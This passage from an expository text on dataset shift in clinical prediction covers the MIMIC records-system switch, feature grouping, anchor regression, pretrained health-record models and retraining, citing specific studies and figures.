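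Researchers know this change well because the records are in a public database, described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016). The database covers 53,423 adult hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012, with an average of 4,579 charted observations each. In *Leveraging Text Representations for Clinical Predictive Tasks*, Naumann (2018) counted about 9,000 items that occur only in the CareVue data and about 3,000 only in the MetaVision data. Laboratory tests and prescriptions had similar codes in both periods. Fluid intake records differed so much in structure that Johnson and colleagues could not merge them and left them in separate tables. The successor database, described in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, no longer includes the CareVue table.

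The patients changed much less than the codes. In Naumann's sample, 10.7% of patients died in hospital during the CareVue years and 8.9% during the MetaVision years. But suppose that one patient in 2006 and another in 2010 both have a heart rate of 118 beats per minute:

| Patient | Item 211 | Item 220045 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 118 | blank |
| 2010 | blank | 118 |

A model trained on records like the first row can learn how item 211 relates to the risk of death, but nothing about item 220045, which is blank for every patient. In 2010, the software fills the blank under item 211 with the same default for every patient, such as the training average, so item 211 no longer helps to rank patients by risk. The same happens to the other bedside measurements.

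### Measuring the damage

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much this harmed predictions. They used 21,877 first stays in intensive care, each lasting at least 36 hours, by patients over 15. They took 181 vital signs and laboratory results, identified by item code, from the first 24 hours of each stay and added seven features for gender and race. The models predicted whether the patient would die in intensive care, which 7.4% did, and whether the stay would last more than three days, which 47.1% did.

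For each measurement and hour, the models received the latest value, an indicator of whether anyone had measured it in that hour, and the time since the last measurement. That makes 543 numbers per hour, or about 13,000 per patient. Nestor and colleagues compared four models:

- Logistic regression calculates a risk from a weighted sum of the inputs.
- A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.
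- An LSTM is a neural network that processes the hours in sequence.
- GRU-D is a similar network designed for data with gaps. When a measurement is missing, its value moves gradually back towards the average, at a rate that the network learns.

They trained each model in four ways. For a test on patients from 2010, the training data would be:

| Training regime | Training data |
|---|---|
| 2001–2002 only | 2001–2002 |
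| Prior year | 2009 |
| Full history | 2001–2009 |
| Year-agnostic | A random half of the patients from all years |

The full-history regime represents a hospital that retrains its model every year on all the data it has. Even so, the random forest's AUROC for predicting death fell by 0.29 between the first test year, 2003, and its worst later year. A drop that large would take a model from 0.85 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. When predicting long stays, the random forest's largest drop was 0.10.

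The lost information included a useful predictor of death. In *Rethinking clinical prediction*, an earlier version of the work, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on only the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside score of how conscious a patient is. The model's AUROC for predicting death stayed above 0.77 as long as staff recorded the score under the same code.

### Why retraining on the full history was not enough

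As in the linear example, a model can't learn the effect of a feature that didn't vary in training, no matter how many CareVue records the hospital adds. Reweighting those records also fails, because none of them resembles a MetaVision record.

After the switch to MetaVision, records with the new columns accumulate slowly in the training data. After one full year, about six in seven records in the full history would still come from CareVue, and the models would have to learn the effects of all the new columns from roughly 2,000 stays and 145 deaths. The old records may even delay the recovery, because the analyst tunes each model's settings on data mostly from CareVue.

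Nestor and colleagues found that most models did not recover quickly, including the LSTM, which is flexible enough to learn new relations. GRU-D was the exception and began to recover after about two years of new data. They suggest that its explicit treatment of missing values may have helped, although they did not test different ways of filling them in.

Training only on the prior year's records removes the old records sooner, but it does not help at the changeover. In 2008 the hospital had no MetaVision records with known outcomes to train on, so the model used for the first MetaVision patients was still trained on CareVue records. The 2018 experiments showed a sudden loss of accuracy at the changeover.

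### Grouping 181 codes into 68 concepts

The repair that worked was to change the features before training. Nestor and colleagues used expert knowledge to group codes for the same measurement. Items 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate". The three CareVue codes for white blood cell count (861, 1127 and 1542) were grouped with the one MetaVision code (220546). The experts also combined codes within a single system, merging MetaVision's separate items for finger-stick, serum and whole-blood glucose into one feature.

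The next step was to convert the values in each group to a common unit and average them, which left 68 features instead of 181. Without the conversion, a normal body temperature of 98.6 °F would enter a Celsius column as 98.6. The two patients in the example now both have a heart rate of 118 in the same column, so a model can use the 2006 patient's outcome to help predict the 2010 patient's.

Grouping also made the data less sparse, because it reduced the number of columns from 181 to 68. More than 90.6% of the hourly values were missing for the raw codes, compared with 78.25% for the groups. On average, the raw version has at most 17 recorded values per hour and the grouped version about 15.

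The table gives the largest drop in AUROC between 2003 and any later year, with yearly retraining on the full history.

| Model | Death, raw codes | Death, grouped | Long stay, raw codes | Long stay, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.11 | No drop |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | No drop |

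Grouping reduced the drop in every case, but the LSTM's AUROC for predicting death still fell by 0.13. A small drop is not always a good sign. With raw codes, logistic regression's AUROC fell less than the random forest's, but it averaged only 0.64, so it had less room to fall.

Some of the remaining drops may be due to chance. With about 145 deaths in a test year, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02, and each drop is calculated from the worst of nine later years. The random forest's drop of 0.06 could therefore combine noise, slower changes in care and a small effect of the new software.

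Models trained on grouped data still needed retraining. In the 2018 version, a random forest trained on grouped data from 2001 and 2002 predicted deaths in 2012 with an AUROC of 0.744. In the 2019 study, random forests retrained every year on grouped data averaged 0.85.

#### What the experts knew

The software change altered almost every bedside feature at once, so the shift was very high-dimensional in terms of the number of columns affected. But these changes had one cause, which the hospital's staff knew about in advance. They could look up both codes for heart rate in the two systems' dictionaries, whereas the model's numerical inputs did not show that the codes meant the same thing. An analyst with the dictionaries could have grouped the matching codes before the first MetaVision patient arrived, without any outcome data from the new system.

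Like relative humidity in the climate models, the groups put old and new data on a common scale, but they can also discard information. The glucose group treats finger-stick and laboratory readings as equivalent, so a model can't learn any difference between them.

The manual work is considerable. *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) presents software that combines 269 raw features into 104 groups. The software also applies limits on plausible values that other researchers had set in consultation with clinicians. It treats values beyond the outer limits as missing and moves less extreme outliers to the nearest valid value. These corrections affected fewer than one measurement in a thousand. The paper lists the hand-made groups as a limitation because someone has to extend them for each new measurement. The groups are also specific to this database, so another hospital would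 need its own.

### Two automatic alternatives

Nestor and colleagues also tried two methods that need no experts. The first, principal component analysis, replaces the original features with a smaller number of weighted combinations that retain as much of the variation as possible. They used it to compress the 543 hourly inputs to 68 components, to match the number of expert groups. Results over time were consistently worse than with the raw codes. The second, a nonlinear method called UMAP, did no better.

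Compression can't repair this kind of change because the method calculates its combinations from the training data. Item 220045 never varies there, so it gets a weight of zero. Data from both systems wouldn't fix this, because the method combines columns that vary together, and the two heart-rate columns are never filled in for the same patient at the same time.

The other method matched items by their text descriptions, using the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies that gives each concept an identifier. If the descriptions of items 211 and 220045 both contain "heart rate", software can assign them the same concept without using patient data. In the 2019 study, this helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat after the changeover, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover.

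Naumann had developed the approach with Gong, Szolovits and Guttag, and his thesis shows both its value and its weaknesses. They counted how often each kind of event occurred in a patient's first day and ignored the measured values, so that the effect of the codes would be easier to see. They then trained a logistic regression on CareVue records and tested it on MetaVision records. For predicting whether a patient would stay more than 11.3 days, with a 24-hour gap between the data and the prediction, the results were:

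| Features | AUROC on MetaVision records |
|---|---|
| All CareVue items | 0.70 |
| Only items found in both systems | 0.74 |
| Concepts from matched text | 0.77 |

The model did better without features that would have been blank in use, and better still with matched concepts. The gains for predicting death were smaller, but at least 0.01.

The matching was difficult because CareVue let staff type their own item descriptions, which led to misspellings and inconsistent abbreviations. The software had been developed mainly for clinical notes, where surrounding sentences help identify a term. The description "ankle brachial index left" produced five concepts, including separate ones for "ankle", "brachial" and "index", although it refers to a single comparison of blood pressures on the left side. Naumann's group kept only the most specific concepts, but a short label often still had several,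 where an expert would know from experience which one was meant.

### How shuffled tests hid the problem

Many researchers had built models on this database before 2019, but their tests did not reveal the drop. To protect patients' privacy, the database's creators had shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount, so all stays appear to fall between 2100 and 2200. Researchers could not put the patients in chronological order, so they divided them at random into training and test groups. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years under a special agreement.

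If patients are split at random into training and test groups, both groups contain patients from both records systems. A model tested on a patient from 2010 was trained on other patients from 2010, whose records use the same codes. The test measures how well the model predicts for patients from the same mix of years as its training data, but a hospital needs to know how well it will predict next year.

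The next table compares average AUROC for predicting death under the two kinds of test. The figures for the time-ordered test are averages over the test years, with retraining on the full history.

| Model | Raw, shuffled | Raw, time order | Grouped, shuffled | Grouped, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
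| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| GRU-D | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

For the random forest with raw codes, shuffling raised the average from 0.76 to 0.82. This gap understates the problem, because the results in time order varied widely between years, with a standard deviation of 0.13. In one year the model was almost useless, which an analyst who saw only the 0.82 would not expect.

Nestor and colleagues emphasise that, for the random forest, grouping nearly closed the gap between the tests. It worked less well for the other models. For the LSTM, the gap was 0.07 with grouped features and only 0.02 with raw codes. The gaps are not due to changes in the hospital alone, because the models for the early test years also had much less training data, which lowers the averages when models are tested in time order.

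Shuffling can also lead an analyst to choose the wrong features. In the shuffled test, principal components improved logistic regression from 0.71 to 0.79 and the LSTM from 0.70 to 0.75, while text matching gave lower scores than the raw codes for all four models. In the time-ordered test, principal components did worse than the raw codes, and only text matching gave some protection.

Researchers without the true dates could still have run part of this test because, as Nestor and colleagues point out, the item codes show which system a record came from. They could have trained a model on CareVue records and tested it on MetaVision records, as Naumann did.

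### Have language models replaced the manual grouping?

The manual approach remained common after 2019. For example, *ricu* (2021), a software package for intensive-care data, includes a dictionary of clinical concepts such as heart rate, which users extend to new databases by adding files. *Automated Hierarchical Graph Construction for Multi-source Electronic Health Records* (2025) calls manual mapping labour-intensive, error-prone and unsustainable as the code systems grow.

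Several recent projects use language models to do part of this work. In one of the clearer tests, *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025) gave 33 language models 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. A search engine retrieved candidates from 73,563 labelled concepts, and the language model chose the best code. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. Twenty-eight of the models scored above 0.8, and ten scored above 0.85.

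These scores are high enough to save work, but a hospital would still have to check the results. If 15% of the 181 codes in the Boston study were matched to the wrong concept, about 27 features would be wrong. The effect would depend on which features they were, since mismatching a coma score would do far more harm than mismatching a rare blood test.

Language models also make errors that a dictionary lookup does not. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026) reports that, without further training, these models invent codes, confuse similar diagnoses and handle rare codes poorly. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, therefore limits their role. Its software accepts a diagnosis code suggested by a language model if the code is billable in the official American table, and otherwise tries to match the name of the diagnosis. It discards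 the model's suggestions for SNOMED, another medical vocabulary, and maps laboratory values without a language model. Checking codes against the table catches invented codes but not real codes for the wrong disease.

*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) combines the two approaches in a different order. The researchers first applied existing mapping tables, then used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for about 4,700 procedure and material codes that the tables did not cover. This limits the language model's errors to codes that would otherwise have had no mapping.

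*Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data* (2025) presents another method, GAME, which avoids choosing a code. It represents each code as a list of numbers, so that codes with similar meanings have similar numbers. Codes that American and French institutions already share serve as fixed points for aligning their local ones. The laboratory tests and prescriptions that kept similar codes in Boston could have served the same purpose. GAME matched codes better than earlier methods, and its developers say it can take in new codes without manual work.

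Other researchers go further and give the prediction model descriptions in place of codes, so it receives the words "heart rate" whether the code is 211 or 220045. According to the trade article *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models*, one study turned patient records into plain text and used a general language model to convert the text into numerical features. Its predictions were as good as or slightly better than those of a specialised medical model on some tasks, but required much more computation. GRASP, a related system described in *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*, similarly places medical concepts from different health systems in a shared space.

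This would have removed much of the problem in Boston, but probably not all of it. The CareVue descriptions contained misspellings and local abbreviations. A current language model should handle these better than the software of 2017 did, though some are ambiguous even to a reader with medical training. Much of the recent work concerns codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, while the Boston models relied on numerical readings. A reading matched to the right concept but recorded in the wrong unit still gives a wrong prediction.

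The evidence so far supports using language models to propose a grouping, with people checking the features that matter most. A score for matching codes does not show how much accuracy a mortality model would lose when the software changes. Researchers would have to repeat the 2019 experiment with automatic groups instead of expert ones to measure that loss, training on earlier records and testing on later ones.

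## Hospital models across years and sites

The Boston hospital kept MetaVision after 2008, so its item codes no longer changed all at once. Its patients, treatments and record-keeping practices continued to change, but more slowly. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, measured how much such changes harm a prediction model. They used only MetaVision records from MIMIC-IV, so the software switch did not affect the results.

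The database gives the true date of each stay only as a three-year range, so the study compared four periods: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Each period has 9,000 to 10,300 patients. Four hours after a patient entered intensive care, a neural network estimated the chances of four outcomes: death within seven days, a stay of more than three further days, the start of invasive ventilation within 24 hours, and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within seven days.

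Networks trained on 2008–2010 data lost the most performance on sepsis, where AUROC had dropped by 0.090 by 2017–2019. Predictions of long stays also worsened, while those of death and ventilation were more stable. Guo and colleagues illustrated the practical effect of the sepsis drop with a hypothetical group of 100 new patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and a model that raises an alert when it predicts a risk above 10%.

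| Training data | Patients from | Sepsis cases missed, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Networks retrained on all the records from 2008 to 2016 had AUROCs up to 0.049 higher in 2017–2019 than networks trained on 2008–2010, but up to 0.071 lower than networks trained on 2017–2019 itself. These are the largest differences among the four tasks, and they may come from different tasks. The networks trained on the newest period had less than half as many training patients, so for some outcomes the age of the records mattered more than their number. These networks serve only as a comparison, because a hospital in 2017 would not yet have the 2018 outcomes needed to train them.

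### Training for stable relations

Ordinary training does not use the period each record came from. Guo and colleagues also tried methods that treat each period as an environment and use the differences between periods.

**Invariant risk minimization** searches for a summary of the features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. If a drug was associated with a high risk of death in one period and a low risk in another, a summary that relied on the drug would fail this condition.

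**Group distributionally robust optimization** minimizes the error in the worst training environment instead of the average error. During training, it gives more weight to the periods with the largest errors. This guards against a model that does well on average but poorly in one period, though the method does not search for invariant relations.

**Distribution matching** makes data from different periods look similar inside the network. One version matches the means and covariances of the network's internal features across periods, and another matches the distributions of its predictions. A third trains a second network to predict which period a patient came from, and adjusts the first network until the second can no longer do so. The matching step doesn't require outcomes, so Guo and colleagues also ran these methods with 100 to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019.

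None of the methods reliably beat ordinary training on the same years. Some did slightly better and others slightly worse, depending on the task. For sepsis, matching with 1,500 unlabelled patients gave 28 false alarms and ordinary retraining gave 29, and each missed three cases.

Distribution matching has a known weakness when the outcome becomes more or less common. The share of patients with long stays rose from 29.8% in 2008–2010 to 35.2% in 2017–2019. If the internal features have exactly the same distribution in both periods, any yes-or-no rule based on them must flag the same share of patients in both. A rule that flags 32.5% is therefore wrong about at least 2.7% of patients in each period, however informative the original records were. Aligning the learned inputs for climate models carried a similar risk of losing information.

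Tuning may also have limited each method's performance. The experimenters chose each method's strength by accuracy on held-out patients from 2014–2016, a period that also supplied training records, and accuracy in a period seen in training is a poor guide to accuracy in other periods. This mostly selected settings so weak that they hardly affected training. But stronger settings did no better in 2017–2019, so tuning can't be the whole explanation.

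A more basic difficulty is that three past periods contain little information about the fourth. The feature averages of three periods are three points, which always lie in a plane, so the differences between them cover at most two directions, however many features the hospital records. Suppose that between 2008 and 2016 the hospital's patients grew older and its doctors ordered more blood tests. If a new guideline in 2017 then changes who receives antibiotics, the link between antibiotics and sepsis changes too, although it looked stable in all three training periods. Shorter periods would give more environments but fewer patients in each, and MIMIC-IV's dates don't allow them.

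Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, obtained a better result with a different kind of shift. They trained models on diabetic patients of one racial group and tested them on the others, using American hospital records from 1999 to 2008. Their method raised the AUROC by about 0.02 on average. It combines invariant features with artificially generated patients, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of invariance alone. A test across racial groups also doesn't show how a model would perform in later years.

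### Anchor regression: bounded shifts in known directions

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) have a narrower aim in *Anchor regression*. They assume that future data will shift in the same directions in which the training environments already differ, though possibly further. The analyst specifies the source of those differences, such as the hospital or the year, which is called the anchor. The anchor may influence the features, the outcome and unrecorded variables, but none of them may influence it.

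Write $r = Y - Xb$ for the residual, the difference between the outcome and the prediction with coefficients $b$. Let $P_A r$ be the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchors can predict. If the anchor is the hospital, $P_A r$ is simply each hospital's average residual. Anchor regression chooses the $b$ that minimizes

$$E\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,E\big[(P_A r)^2\big]$$

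The first term measures errors among patients at the same hospital, and the second measures how far off the predictions are for a hospital as a whole. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term.

With $\gamma = 1$, the two terms sum to the mean squared error, which gives ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ grows, the term for the hospital averages dominates, and in the limit the method becomes instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects from a variable that affects the outcome only through the features. If the hospital is such a variable, the limiting coefficients are causal. The predictions from anchor regression don't require that assumption, because the coefficients don't have to be causal.

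The analyst can do the calculation with ordinary least squares, after multiplying each hospital's average of every feature and of the outcome by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ and leaving each patient's deviation from those averages unchanged.

#### Two hospitals

An example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues has simple enough equations to work through by hand. The medical labels here are only an illustration. Let $X$ be a patient's days of sedation and $Y$ the days in intensive care, both relative to the average, and let $H$ be the severity of the illness, which nobody records:

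$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

$H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each hospital treats half the patients. The first sedates its patients for a day longer than average ($A = 1$), and the second for a day less than average ($A = -1$). Each extra day of sedation prolongs the stay by one day. But within each hospital, patients who are sedated longer also tend to be sicker, so their stays are two days longer for each extra day of sedation.

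Substituting the equations into the residual gives

$$r = (1-b)A + (3-b)H + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y$$

Only the first part depends on the hospital, so the quantity to minimize is

$$(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 + \gamma(1-b)^2$$

and its minimum lies at

$$b = \frac{4+\gamma}{2+\gamma}$$

Least squares gives a coefficient of 1.67, which is between the slope within hospitals and the causal effect. With $\gamma = 5$ the coefficient is 1.29, and it approaches the causal value of 1 as $\gamma$ grows.

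In a third hospital that sedates its patients $t$ days longer than average, the model's expected squared error is $(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2(1+t^2) + 1$. The last column of the table gives the error in a hospital that has average sedation habits but whose patients are sicker by 2 units of $H$.

| Method | $b$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=5$ | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 14.33 | 10.33 |
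| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 6.06 | 15.78 |
| Instrumental variables ($\gamma\to\infty$) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 21.00 |

Least squares is best in a hospital like the two in the training data ($t=1$). Anchor regression is somewhat less accurate there but better at moderate shifts. The causal coefficient is best only when the shift is very large, because it does not use the information that sedation gives about severity.

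#### The guarantee and its limits

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the quantity minimized by anchor regression equals a worst-case error:

$$E\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,E\big[(P_A r)^2\big] = \max_{\text{shifts in } C^\gamma} E_{\text{shift}}\big[(Y - Xb)^2\big]$$

The set $C^\gamma$ contains the shifts that point in the anchors' directions and whose squared size is at most $\gamma$ times that of the shifts in training. In the example, this means $t^2 \le \gamma$. With $\gamma = 5$, the method covers any third hospital whose sedation habits differ from the average by up to 2.24 days. Its largest error in that range is 4.43, compared with 5.44 for least squares and 5 for the causal coefficient, and no other coefficient has a smaller maximum.

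Anchor regression offers no guarantee for shifts in directions in which the training hospitals did not differ. In the hospital with sicker patients, its error was 1.5 times that of least squares, and increasing $\gamma$ made it worse. The two training hospitals differed in sedation but had equally sick patients, so the penalty moved the coefficient in the wrong direction for a change in severity.

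If the training hospitals had differed in severity instead, the same method would have moved the coefficient in the opposite direction. In that case, $A$ appears in the equation for $H$ rather than the equation for $X$, and the coefficient becomes $(4+3\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 5$, this is 2.71, and the error among the sicker patients is 4.35, compared with 21 for the causal coefficient of 1. A causal relation therefore does not protect against all shifts, because an unrecorded variable can shift too.

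The averages at two hospitals differ in only one direction, so data from them can't protect a model against shifts in sedation and severity separately. Adding hospitals helps only if their averages differ in new directions. The proof also assumes that every relation is linear and that the coefficients linking the variables stay fixed. If a new sedative added half a day to the stay instead of a whole day, the guarantee would not cover the hospital even if its averages stayed the same.

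### Nine intensive-care databases

Hospitals differ in many ways at once. A well-known example is a sepsis model that Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, developed using records from 2013 to 2015. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that at a different site and in later years (Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019), the model performed below expectations and raised many false alarms.

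Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tested anchor regression on 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. Other researchers had already grouped matching measurements in the data with the *ricu* dictionary, so differing item codes were no longer the main obstacle. The Boston hospital appears twice, once with its CareVue records and once with its MetaVision records.

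The models had 100 to 200 inputs and four tasks. Two tasks were to predict whether a patient would develop circulatory failure within eight hours and whether a patient would develop severe kidney injury within 48 hours. The other two were to forecast blood levels of lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, and creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail.

Londschien and colleagues used six databases of mainly adult patients, leaving out each in turn for testing and training on the other five. They reserved three unusual databases for testing only: a Chinese children's hospital, a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections, and a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records. The anchor was the database a patient came from.

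Besides the linear method, they developed anchor boosting. Ordinary boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the previous ones. Anchor boosting adds the anchor penalty to those errors. It can represent curves and interactions, but it lacks the linear method's worst-case guarantee. Outside the range of the training data, trees predict a constant, which limits how far a forecast can go wrong.

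#### Small percentages, many patients

In the creatinine forecasts, anchor boosting lowered the mean squared error by about 1% in four of the databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. The linear version lowered it by 1–3% in three databases. For predictions of kidney injury in the children's hospital, a measure of accuracy suited to rare events improved by about 4%. Some databases showed no clear gain.

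These improvements are much smaller than the differences in how difficult prediction is at each hospital. Londschien and colleagues judged them by calculating how many local patients a hospital would need to build an equally good model from its own records. In several databases, including the CareVue records, matching the best anchor model took roughly twice as many local patients as matching the same model without the penalty. A 1% gain can be equivalent to doubling the number of patients because extra patients improve a model only slowly.

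The gains were largest where the outside data were least useful, which agrees with the theory. But a hospital can only obtain them with a suitable $\gamma$, which is difficult to find. The usual procedure is to leave out each training database in turn and choose the value that works best on average. It mostly selected values between 1 and 4, which suited the core databases but were too low for the unusual ones. Guo and colleagues' selection procedure had also produced weak settings. An analyst can't estimate the size of an unprecedented shift from the shifts in the training data.

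The best $\gamma$ also depended on the ordinary penalty on coefficients in the linear models. Making that penalty ten times as strong reduced the best $\gamma$ to about a tenth of its value. The choice of anchor mattered less. Londschien and colleagues replaced the database as anchor with combinations of ward, insurance, type of admission and year, and even with diagnosis codes that staff assign at the end of a stay. Those codes violate the assumption that nothing influences the anchor, but using them as anchors improved some of the lactate forecasts.

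### How much local data makes outside data unnecessary

A hospital with a few patients of its own can combine them with an outside model. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues choose the coefficients that minimize

$$\sum_{i \in \text{local}} (y_i - x_i \beta)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \beta - \hat\beta_{\text{outside}} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat\beta_{\text{outside}}$ are the coefficients learned elsewhere. A large $\alpha$ keeps the new coefficients close to the old ones, and a small $\alpha$ lets the local patients decide. This avoids the difficulty in the worked example with two hundred coefficients, where a full refit on too few new records made the forecasts worse. For boosted trees, they keep the rules that divide patients into groups and update only the predicted value in each group.

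In tests with 25 or more local patients, the best approach depended on how many there were. With very few, the outside model worked best unchanged. With more, refitting it on the local patients worked better. With enough, a model trained only on local patients was best, and adding outside data did not improve it.

For five of the six core databases, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the task. They stopped helping once a hospital had roughly 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. Some of the higher figures are extrapolated from the measured curves, beyond the number of patients available. At the children's hospital, by contrast, the records of hundreds of thousands of mostly adult patients were only as useful as those of about 100 local children for forecasting lactate and creatinine.

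These thresholds may be too low for a hospital that wants to predict next year's outcomes. Londschien and colleagues split each database at random by patient, which hides changes over time, as the shuffled tests in Boston did. A unit that treats 4,000 patients a year needs two and a half years to collect data on 10,000 patients and more than twelve years to reach 50,000. By then its oldest records would be out of date in the way that hurt the sepsis models in Boston. Outside data age too, but a recent database from elsewhere could be more useful than decade-old local records.

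### Pretraining on patient records

Another approach is to learn general patterns from as many patients as possible before training for any particular outcome. Guo tested this with records from Stanford's hospitals a year after leading the comparison of invariance methods.

The team converted each patient's history into a sequence of days, each with codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests. They then trained a neural network on up to 1.8 million patients to predict the next day's codes. This step, called pretraining, needs no outcome labels because the next day's codes are already in the records. The team then froze the network and used it to summarize each patient's history in 800 numbers. A logistic regression on those numbers predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, a transfer to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days.

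The comparison model was a logistic regression that took its inputs directly from the codes in a patient's record and when they appeared. Guo and colleagues trained both models on admissions from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on later ones. In the tasks where accuracy fell, the pretrained model lost an average of 3% of its AUROC after five to nine years, and the comparison model lost 7%. For predicting transfers to intensive care, the losses on 2017–2021 admissions were 3.3% and 8.0%.

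Readmission was the exception, with the pretrained model losing 7.3% and the comparison model 4.4%. Pretraining gave no advantage on this task even in the original years. Calibration improved in some cases and got worse in others, so a hospital that acts whenever a predicted risk passes 10% would have to check calibration separately.

The advantage doesn't come only from the neural network. Networks of the same design, trained directly on each outcome without pretraining, ranked patients no better than the pretrained version and often worse. Part of the benefit may come from how the team prepared the codes. For every diagnosis, they also entered the broader categories it belongs to, so a code for impacted earwax in both ears also counted as a disorder of the external ear. Like the expert groups in Boston, these categories can stay the same when the detailed codes change.

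Larger pretraining sets gave better results, especially with a transformer. The larger sets also included more recent years, so the improvement may not be due to size alone.

Later work has tested such models more often across sites than across years. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) found that classifiers built on a pretrained model's features can be much less accurate when applied unchanged to a new dataset, and that further training the pretrained model can reduce this loss. Burger and colleagues built a large pretrained model for intensive care in 2025. Londschien and colleagues report that, at a new site, it was about as accurate as a model trained on several thousand local patients, similar to their own result with boosted trees. Quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

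*Drift Happens* (2026), a comparison of network designs in three domains, identifies the use of a frozen pretrained network as one of two main influences on how fast accuracy declines. The model that declined least was not always the best, as with logistic regression on the raw codes in Boston. In one test, the steadiest network lost 7.1 percentage points on later years, but it had started at 62.3% accuracy in a task where guessing gives 50%. Less steady networks were still right about 79% of the time after losing almost twice as much. In three of the four Stanford tasks, the pretrained version ranked patients better in both the early and later years.

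### Retraining often

During the coronavirus pandemic, conditions changed within months. In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* (2022), Roland, Böck and colleagues trained models to detect infections from routine blood tests at a hospital in Linz, Austria. The models used the 100 most frequently recorded features, and a PCR test within 48 hours provided the correct answer. The researchers also included patients from 2019 as additional examples of people without the disease.

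With all patients shuffled, boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.963. Tested only on patients from 2020, they reached 0.917. Many of the 2020 patients had been suspected of having Covid, and infected and uninfected patients are harder to tell apart when they have similar symptoms. When Roland and colleagues trained on data up to October and tested on November and December, the AUROC fell to 0.814. The share of positive cases rose from about 4% to 30% between those periods. That rise alone would not lower an AUROC, so something else must have contributed, such as different patients, new variants or changes in testing.

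Scarce training data may explain part of the last drop. Only 291 of the 1,037 positive cases dated from before November, so the model in the time-ordered test trained on fewer than half as many positive examples as the model in the shuffled test.

Roland and colleagues advise hospitals to retrain often, to give recent patients more weight, and to keep measuring accuracy on new cases. This was practical for Covid because outcomes were known within two days and boosted trees take little computing time. Their weighting keeps older records in use, and there is some evidence against dropping them. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), models trained on records from the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Boston made predictions for patients at Duke in North Carolina. A model trained only on the latest year lost 11.5% of its accuracy within two years. Networks trained only on the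 newest period did best in the 2022 study, but Guo and colleagues tested them on that same period.

Training for the worst case gave the slowest decline at Duke, 1.77% over eight years, but from the lowest starting point. The paper's own method, designed to keep current accuracy while slowing the decline, lost 2.64% over two years. A hospital that can retrain every few months needs such protection less than one that must rely on the same model for years.

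Retraining also requires correct answers. The hospital in Linz wanted to screen patients with blood tests because PCR tests were slow and expensive, but it could update the model only if it kept running PCR tests on some patients. If it tested only the patients the model flagged, it would learn nothing about the infections the model missed.

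## Income prediction across American states: many small, random changes

Data from a poorly matched place can make a model worse, even though outside data helped hospitals that had few patients of their own. Jeong and Rothenhäusler show this by using American census records to predict the logarithm of a person's income from characteristics such as occupation. They start with a limited number of records from California, add more and more from Puerto Rico, and test the model on another state, where they know residents' characteristics but not their incomes.

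They fit boosted trees in three ways. Equal weighting treats all records alike. Importance weighting gives more weight to individual records that resemble those of the test state, but this tends to fail when many features differ. Their own method gives one weight to all the Californian records and another to all the Puerto Rican ones. The table shows how the mean squared error changed as they added the Puerto Rican records.

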